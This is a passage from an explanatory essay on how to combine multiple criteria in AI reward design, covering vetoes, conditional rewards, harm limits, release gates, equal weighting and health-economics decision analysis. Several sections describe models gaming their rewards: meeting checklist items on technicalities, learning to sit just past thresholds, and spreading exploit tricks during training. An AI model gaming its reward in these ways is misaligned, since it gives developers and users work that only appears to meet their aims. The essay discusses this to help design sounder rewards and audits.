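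In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use a veto against more serious mistakes. They trained a model to answer questions about images, giving half the main reward for the right final answer and half for meeting a checklist. Some checklist items describe pitfalls, such as reporting an object that isn't in the picture. A response that falls into one loses the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the checklist, whereas in Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum it would lose only some points.

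The instructions for writing these checklists call an essential item the "validity floor" of an answer, but an answer that fails one loses only the points for that item. Only pitfalls trigger the veto. The judge that enforces it sees the answer and the text of the criterion, but not the image. If the model that wrote the checklist misread a chart, a correct answer could lose all its points for contradicting the mistake.

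Adding the checklist raised the average on four general and academic measures from 66.25 to 67.74, and to 68.04 when the team also assigned credit to particular parts of an answer. Tian and colleagues didn't test a version without the veto, so the partial credit for correct steps could account for all of these gains.

### Testing the veto itself

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using a method that looks for new exploits during training. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the model's answer meets a criterion only on a technicality, the judge either rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint. In one case, a user wanted a sports broadcast script, but the checklist required only a script, and the model wrote a Python program. The judge then added a constraint that the script had to be a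 sports broadcast, not a programming script.

The reward is

r = (share of all criteria met) × Π sⱼ

where the product covers the added constraints and each sⱼ is 1 if the answer respects the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. On a checklist of ten items, an answer that violates only an added constraint would get 0.9 from a plain average. The veto reduces this to 0.

The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the veto. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers to difficult requests with another model's. InfoBench measures the share of requirements met, and the FollowBench figure is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

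| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checklist, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Added constraints, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Added constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, found without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

Using the constraints as a veto gave better results on all three scores than averaging the same kind of constraints into the reward. The differences are small, and the two runs may have used different constraints, because the judge wrote them in response to each model's answers. Still, this is the best evidence in these papers that a veto can provide a benefit that an extra item in a sum doesn't.

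In the last row, the judge had to recognise exploits without a reference answer. Human reviewers agreed with 67.1 per cent of its decisions, compared with 99.1 per cent when it had a reference answer. The resulting model did worse on both InfoBench and FollowBench than one trained on the original checklist. Some of the harm may come from badly rewritten criteria, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a veto magnifies the effect of a wrong constraint. A good answer that fails such a constraint loses a tenth of its points if the constraint is one of ten items in an average, but all of them if it is a veto.

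Wrong vetoes do different damage in training than they do at a gate. Random errors mostly add noise, and the model can still learn from thousands of other answers. But if the vetoes consistently penalise the same harmless behaviour, such as quoting a foreign phrase, the model learns to avoid it.

### Removing a gain without adding a prize

A weighted sum can discourage an exploit by rewarding the model for avoiding it, but the model can then exploit that reward too. For example, a model rewarded for avoiding garbled text in its pictures could earn points by leaving out text altogether, even when the user asked for it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead uses a veto, which adds no reward for avoiding the exploit.

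The method trains an image generator with separate rewards for visual appeal, for including what the user requested and, on some prompts, for leaving out what the user didn't want. It normalises each reward before adding them. If a detector finds a known exploit, it changes only the reward for appeal, z:

adjusted z = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if the detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If a picture contains garbled text, an appeal of 1.5 gives a reward of 0, while an appeal of −0.5 gives a reward of −0.5. A picture without the exploit gets no bonus.

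This makes the veto mild. A picture with below-average appeal loses nothing for containing garbled text, and an attractive one with garbled text can still get a positive total by including everything the user requested. A veto this mild may be acceptable for a spoiled napkin in a picture, but it would be far too weak for instructions that could injure someone.

The team examined 205 failures of an earlier version and found two exploits: unwanted or garbled text, and photographic realism where the user had asked for a style such as a storybook illustration. Adding the veto didn't improve the overall results. An AI judge preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's in 63.5 per cent of comparisons with the veto and 64.2 per cent without it. Clean text was the main reason for 9 per cent of the wins with the veto and 3 per cent of the wins without it. Averaging the parameters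 of the two versions gave a model that won 66.0 per cent of comparisons.

Deciding when a rule should apply made a clearer difference. A country road in an Impressionist style may reasonably include a woman or some flowers, so penalising every unrequested object makes little sense for that prompt. When the team applied the reward for leaving things out only to prompts that called for strict obedience, the win rate rose from 60.5 to 64.2 per cent, and from 52.0 to 58.1 per cent when another model supplied the appeal scores. A veto on answers about chest pain needs a similar condition, because requiring every medical answer to recommend an ambulance would produce bad advice on hay fever.

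### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A developer can also give one criterion priority by making the reward for another depend on it. In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues compared this with changing the weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. Staying within the limit was much easier to learn than answering correctly. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

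They tried to make correctness the priority again by keeping its weight at 1 and lowering the weight on length. They also tried a conditional reward, which gave credit for brevity only if the answer was correct. The table shows the results with GDPO, averaged over five tests. Before training, the model got 68.0 per cent right and exceeded the length limit 54.2 per cent of the time.

| Weight on length | Correct, ordinary reward | Too long, ordinary reward | Correct, conditional reward | Too long, conditional reward |
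|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.8% | 0.2% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 68.7% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 69.3% | 1.6% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Cutting the weight on length by three-quarters raised accuracy by half a percentage point. Making the reward conditional raised it by 1.6 points at the original weight and 1.9 at the lowest, but more answers were too long. On the AIME competition problems, at equal weights, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. A developer who puts correctness first would want this change, but one who values brevity highly might not.

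With GRPO, the conditional reward didn't help at equal weights. Average accuracy stayed at 68.3 per cent, and overlong answers rose from 0.9 to 10.7 per cent. It did help at lower weights. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent at a weight of 0.25, though 20.2 per cent of answers were then too long.

The formulas may explain why lower weights had so little effect under GRPO. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong. With the ordinary reward, each short answer gets the length weight w and each long one gets 0. GRPO then divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Both are proportional to w, so w cancels out, and a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short wrong answers as strongly as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight in such a group but still pushes the model only towards brevity. With the conditional reward, all 16 answers get 0, so there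 is no push.

The experiment tested ratios only up to four to one. A much smaller weight on length might have helped more under GDPO, but a developer would have to find it by trial and error. With the conditional reward, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one at any positive weight on length.

The same rule can be applied to the chest-pain answers. If the developer counts completeness only when urgency is at least 50, answer A keeps its 64 points and answer B drops from 70 to 30. An answer that scores 49 on urgency and 100 on completeness would gain 40 points from one more point of urgency, so the judge's errors near the threshold would matter a great deal. Lv and colleagues' partial credit avoids this jump but allows some compensation again.

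Meta used two reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both with scores between 0 and 1. The reward was the helpfulness score unless the prompt was marked as likely to draw unsafe answers or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. In either case, the reward was the safety score alone, so being more helpful could not raise it.

This kept the reward of an unsafe answer under 0.15, but a safe answer could still get a lower reward. On an unmarked prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 got 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 got 0.05. A developer who wants every answer below the floor to get a lower reward than every answer above it has to subtract enough from the failing answers' rewards that the two ranges don't overlap.

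### Limits on average harm

Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, treats safety as a limit instead of a score to maximise. One model estimates an answer's reward for helpfulness, r, and another estimates its cost in harm, c. Training then aims to

maximise E[r] while keeping E[c] ≤ d

where d is the limit and E is an average over prompts and answers. The usual way to solve this is to train on r − λc. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare.

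The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and the algorithm finds the weight, which is better than guessing one. But at any point in training the model is still learning from a weighted sum, so enough helpfulness can make up for harm.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, harmless answers can also compensate for harmful ones. Suppose harmless answers have negative costs, harmful ones have positive costs, and the limit is 0. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit despite giving a very harmful answer. It could give another and still meet the limit if it lowered the costs of its harmless answers, for example by being even more cautious on questions about cooking.

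Rectified policy optimisation, a later method by Peng and colleagues, addresses this by applying a limit to each prompt. It penalises costs above the limit but gives no credit for costs below it:

E[max(0, c(x))] ≤ 0

Here c(x) is the average cost of the model's answers to prompt x. If the 100 answers in the example came from 100 different prompts, the left side would be 0.5, and the model would fail. Safe answers about cooking could no longer offset a dangerous one about medicine.

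Harmless answers could still offset harmful ones within a single prompt, because c(x) is also an average. If the model answers the same question about chest pain 100 times, 99 harmless answers can offset one that tells the patient to stay at home. To prevent this, a developer could apply max(0, c) to each answer before averaging, or limit the share of answers whose cost exceeds a fixed level. A limit of one severe failure in 10,000 answers specifies how often patients may receive such an answer, but checking it takes a great many answers. Even if 10,000 test answers contained no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000.

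### Gates on a system's release

A company deciding whether to release a model faces the same choice between one total and several limits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate limits for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the framework's High level in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risk before deploying it. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. Low risk in cybersecurity doesn't reduce the safeguards required against biological weapons.

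Suppose a company instead used a composite safety score, which averaged scores from 0 to 1 in each of the three areas, and required at least 0.8. A model with scores of 1, 1 and 0.4 would pass. If the company then added two more areas to the average, a model could pass with a zero in one area and 1 in the other four. Testing for more dangers would therefore weaken the protection against each of the original ones, whereas adding a separate limit leaves the existing limits unchanged.

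Separate limits produce more false alarms, but a company with three release gates can investigate each alarm, which nobody can do for every answer in a training run. The investigation needs rules for retesting. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10 per cent of the time, a company that repeats it until the model passes has a 27 per cent chance of getting a pass within three independent attempts.

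Missing results also need different treatment in training and at a release gate. In Tian and colleagues' training method, a pitfall doesn't count as a violation if the call to the judge fails. This is sensible in training, because a network fault shouldn't affect what the model learns. At a release gate, the same rule would let a model pass untested.

The limits in OpenAI's framework aren't completely fixed either, because they can depend on what other developers do. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

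## Choosing from a list and optimising against a score

Appraisers have learned most of what they know about weighted sums from choosing among a few existing options. The British waste committee scored 14 variants, discussed the result and was free to ignore it. In training, one pass through Gunjal and colleagues' 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 answers to each, produces 320,000 scored answers, and the scores change what the model writes next. Some lessons from appraisal therefore matter more in training, and others matter less.

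### A shortlist and a search

The biggest difference between choosing from a list and training a model is that training searches for high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns 30 undeserved points, enough to beat any answer without it. Someone choosing from five answers has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing the trick. Among 10,000 sampled answers it is almost certain to appear, and training then makes it more common. The lessons about compensation, missing criteria and unreliable judges therefore matter more in training, because the model can learn to exploit a fault that would rarely affect a shortlist.

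A reward formula also has to work for every prompt, whereas an analyst with one shortlist can fit the weights to the options on it. Scale ranges and preferential independence are therefore harder to get right for a reward formula. Close calls matter less in training than when a government chooses a site, because random errors mostly average out.

Nobody overrules individual results during training, so all the lessons apply more strongly there than in appraisal, where people have relied on discussion to catch what their formulas missed. But developers can revise their weights after seeing the results. They can train three small models, each with different reward weights, and read their answers, whereas a government can't bury the same waste three times to see which weights work best. Biases in how people set weights therefore do less damage if developers treat the first weights as a guess.

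Training also stops well short of the highest possible reward, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the search further. Both facts weaken the warnings somewhat, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 50 training steps were enough to do serious harm.

### The case for equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes a serious case that exact weights hardly matter. It reviews attempts to predict an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several scores. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome. The correlations for random weights are averages over 10,000 sets of weights in which only the direction of each score's effect was fixed. The correlations for fitted weights come from cases that were not used to estimate the weights.

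| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every row and better than the fitted weights in three of the four. Fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the cases used to estimate them, a problem equal weights can't have. The 0.19 in the last row is based on only 23 students. Dawes and a colleague also predicted how happy couples said they were by subtracting their rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. The correlation was 0.40 among 27 people in Oregon.

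Decision analysts call this a flat maximum, meaning that a wide range of weights gives results close to the best possible. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, offered a general proof. Suppose the correct weights for k unrelated predictors are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing them all with 0.5 loses, on average, k/48 of the variation in the outcome, or about 2 percentage points per predictor. (Wainer gave half that figure because of a slip in the calculation.)

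If this held for AI rewards, a developer could give every checklist item one point and spend the effort on choosing the items.

### When the criteria conflict

The result depends on the criteria not being negatively correlated. That is reasonable in prediction, where test scores and past grades are both signs of ability. It may also be reasonable for a science checklist whose items all test the same understanding. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, showed what happens otherwise. For two criteria with equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between totals with the correct weights, w and 1 − w, and totals with equal weights is

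√[(1 + ρ) / (2 − 4(1 − ρ)w(1 − w))]

With correct weights of 0.75 and 0.25, this is 0.96 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.89 when ρ is 0. It falls to 0.76 when ρ is −0.5 and about 0.35 when ρ is −0.93.

Negative correlations between criteria are normal among options worth choosing between. Rejecting an option that another one dominates requires no weights. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, and with two criteria, moving along it to gain on one always means losing on the other. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) describes a simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options, five criteria and correct weights in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Totals with equal weights had a correlation of 0.75 with the correct totals across all the options, but only 0.51 across the 100 on the frontier. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are in the right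 order but much too similar, gave correlations of 0.97 across all the options and 0.96 on the frontier.

Dawes and McClelland draw different lessons from how Denver's police chose new ammunition in the 1970s. Officials wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from firing back without causing unnecessary injury, but they couldn't agree on how to weight these two aims. Researchers therefore weighted them equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on both. Everyone accepted it, and Dawes presents this as a success for simple addition.

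McClelland calculates that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever weights were used. On scales from 0 to 1 for stopping power and avoiding injury, they scored (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). Equal weights pick the middle one. For someone whose correct weight on stopping power was 0.7, that bullet scores 0.45 overall and the last one 0.70, so using equal weights loses over a third of the available value. Equal weights were good enough for replacing a bullet that was worse on both criteria, but the choice among the best three depended on the weights.

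Choosing between answers probably gets harder as training goes on. At first, a better answer is often better on every criterion, so almost any weights will reward it. Once the model has made the easy improvements, its answers differ mainly in which criteria they do worse on in order to do better on others.

Roughly correct weights can be enough even on the frontier. In one of McClelland's examples, the available options lie on the curve x² + y² = 1 and the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option is (0.95, 0.32). Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 lead to an option worth over 98 per cent as much. Equal weights lead to (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 90 per cent as much, and reversing the correct weights leads to an option worth only 60 per cent as much. Errors in the weights lose more value when the frontier is closer to a straight line. These percentages describe only the weighted total. With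 equal weights, the score on the more important criterion falls from 0.95 to 0.71, which could be a large loss if that criterion is safety.

The flat maximum also depends on the criteria being complete and on high scores still meaning what they meant before anyone optimised for them. Grades predict success because applicants usually earn them by learning something, but a model can add facts to an answer without giving better advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a missing criterion helped far more than changing the weights, as Dawes would have expected, but the weighted sum was still unsafe to optimise.

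### Compromises a weighted sum can't reach

A weighted sum can never select some options, whatever the weights. Suppose a model can respond to a risky question in three ways, scored from 0 to 1 on safety and helpfulness. A refusal gets (1, 0), full instructions get (0, 1), and a cautious partial answer gets (0.4, 0.4). If safety has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest total. It does rank first if the two scores are combined by taking their minimum or their product, because the other two responses then get zero.

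McClelland notes that when the frontier bends inwards like this, the highest-scoring option is always an extreme. A developer who thinks the model refuses too often might lower the safety weight from 0.51 to 0.49. The highest-scoring response then changes directly from refusal to full instructions, skipping the compromise.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this. In theory, training with the penalty makes each response's probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). If the three responses start out equally likely and the two weights are equal, the partial answer's probability falls from 16 per cent at β = 0.1 to 0.3 per cent at β = 0.02, where the penalty is weaker.

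A model that alternates between refusing and giving full instructions averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the partial answer on both values. Yet every single output fails one value completely. Whether alternation counts as better depends on whether the developer averages before or after applying a rule such as the minimum:

| Behaviour | Average scores | Weighted total, equal weights | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
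|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the partial answer | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alternating | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging first makes sense when the same people receive all the outputs. A mobile clinic that visits two villages on alternate days may serve both better than one parked halfway between them. But a chatbot's answers go to different people, and refusing one user doesn't protect another who receives dangerous instructions. Its developer should therefore apply the rule to each answer before averaging, as with limits on harm.

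### The dispute over a single reward

This distinction helps with a dispute in reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, understand tides and persuade people to help. They treat reward as a single number, or scalar, and say that it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They also argue that a method for maximising one general reward covers the special cases.

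In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note how closely the pebble collector resembles a well-known thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclips regardless of the consequences. They object that maximising a weighted sum can't produce some policies, and that suitable weights can be hard to find even when they exist. In their own work on avoiding side effects, some problems took much longer to tune with a single reward than with several. They want the agent to receive a separate reward for each objective, along with a function that describes how the user values different combinations of those rewards.

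That function also produces a single number, so the disagreement is partly about when to combine the rewards. For a chatbot that writes one answer, a developer can multiply the separate scores or apply a floor to them, then use the result as the reward. The inward bend is then not a problem, because a single reward can express any fixed ranking of individual answers. The example of the three responses is therefore an argument against weighted sums, not against all scalar rewards.

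Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case when an agent takes many steps. For example, an agent might earn points for completing errands as long as it spends no more than £100 in total. It can buy a £10 ticket at the start but not after it has spent £95, so it has to know its running total. If it receives only a final score, it also gets no feedback until the end, which slows learning. With separate rewards, it can learn along the way what each action achieved and cost.

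They also point out that people's values change. An agent trained on one fixed reward must then learn again, whereas some methods with several rewards learn a set of policies in advance and choose among them later. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shortcut for language models in which developers train a copy of the model for each objective and blend the copies' parameters to suit the user. But they acknowledge that most existing methods work efficiently only with a small number of objectives, and that most research considers two to four. A medical checklist, by comparison, can have 30 items. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, suggests that a single policy may be enough when preferences are fixed.

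### Whether to compute a total

Health economists have disagreed about whether to compute a total at all. Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018), in *Does MCDA Trump CEA?*, defend cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares a treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit. They argue that when a budget is fixed, funding a new drug takes care away from other patients. MCDA often leaves out this loss, and to be consistent it would have to score the displaced care on every criterion too. They also object to overlapping criteria in frameworks such as EVIDEM.

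They don't think cost-effectiveness should decide everything. For considerations such as protecting families from ruinous bills, they suspect that a committee decides better when it sees the evidence itself than when it sees a weighted figure, which may be falsely precise. They call this a conjecture and say that whether a numerical rule or a committee's judgement works better is an empirical question.

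Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues (2019), in *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies*, looked for a way forward. The 23 experts, who included Thokala and Morton, distinguish three forms of MCDA:

| Form | How the committee uses the table of criteria | Studies in their review |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Discusses it without computing a total | 1 |
| Quantitative | Computes weighted totals, then discusses the ranking | 35 |
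| With decision rules | Applies a few explicit rules, then discusses the rest | 0 |

Baltussen and colleagues recommend at least the qualitative form of multi-criteria analysis, which makes a committee consider the same criteria each time, though forceful members can still dominate the discussion. Combining scores into a total reduces that risk and the mental effort. But they share the worry about displaced care and advise against including cost as a criterion in the total.

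The review found no studies of decision rules, but health agencies were already using them. In the Netherlands, the limit for an initial recommendation was €20,000 per year of healthy life gained for mild conditions, €50,000 for severe ones and €80,000 for very severe ones. A committee then discussed whether anything else should change the recommendation. Such rules still give no credit to a treatment that doesn't work, but a small difference in severity can reverse the result. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, where severe conditions began at 0.4, a treatment costing €45,000 per year gained would fail for a condition rated 0.39 and pass for one rated 0.41. A committee can correct for that, but a model in training would learn to get just past the threshold.

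Experts at meetings held by the British and Dutch agencies had rejected weighted totals and insisted on deliberation. *Beyond the numbers* (2020), a response to the review, welcomed its comparison of the three forms but criticised the quantitative one. Yet there is little evidence that discussion corrects a bad total. Only 10 of the 35 quantitative studies reported any deliberation, and it changed the ranking in three. Baltussen and colleagues can't tell whether the participants agreed with the totals or deferred to them.

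Their best practical argument for totals is workload. In 2012 and 2013, Colombia's agency had to assess hundreds of technologies with very little capacity. Training is a far more extreme case, since no committee could discuss 320,000 answers. Developers need an automatic way to score them, but people can still discuss the scoring rule and what it produces.

### Substitutes for a committee

A good discussion can bring up something the criteria left out, and the committee has the authority to change the decision in response. During training, an audit can find such omissions if it uses criteria kept out of the reward, like the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Someone also needs the authority to stop the run or rewrite the reward, preferably under a rule agreed beforehand, because the training score may be high even when the audit finds a problem.

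An audit becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the best audit score. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will appear about 3.7 points better than it is. Adding the audit's criteria to the reward makes the audit even less reliable, because the model then optimises against them directly. The final check therefore needs criteria and prompts that played no part in earlier choices.

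People can also read samples of answers. They would have to read about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 100 answers. They could find problems faster by starting with cases where a judge with the checklist and a judge without it prefer different answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel often did. Li and colleagues' search for exploits automates part of this work, but its judge was much less reliable without a reference answer.

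A developer could also bring back the shortlist by training five small models with different weights and combination rules, then asking clinicians to compare the models' answers to the same emergencies instead of asking them for one set of weights. Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent learns several policies and the people affected choose one. Clinicians would find it easier to judge what each reward produces than to judge what a weight of 0.3 means. Some of the models should use rules other than a weighted sum, or the best compromise may not be on the list. The clinicians should also read individual answers before they see any totals, so that they don't defer to the numbers.
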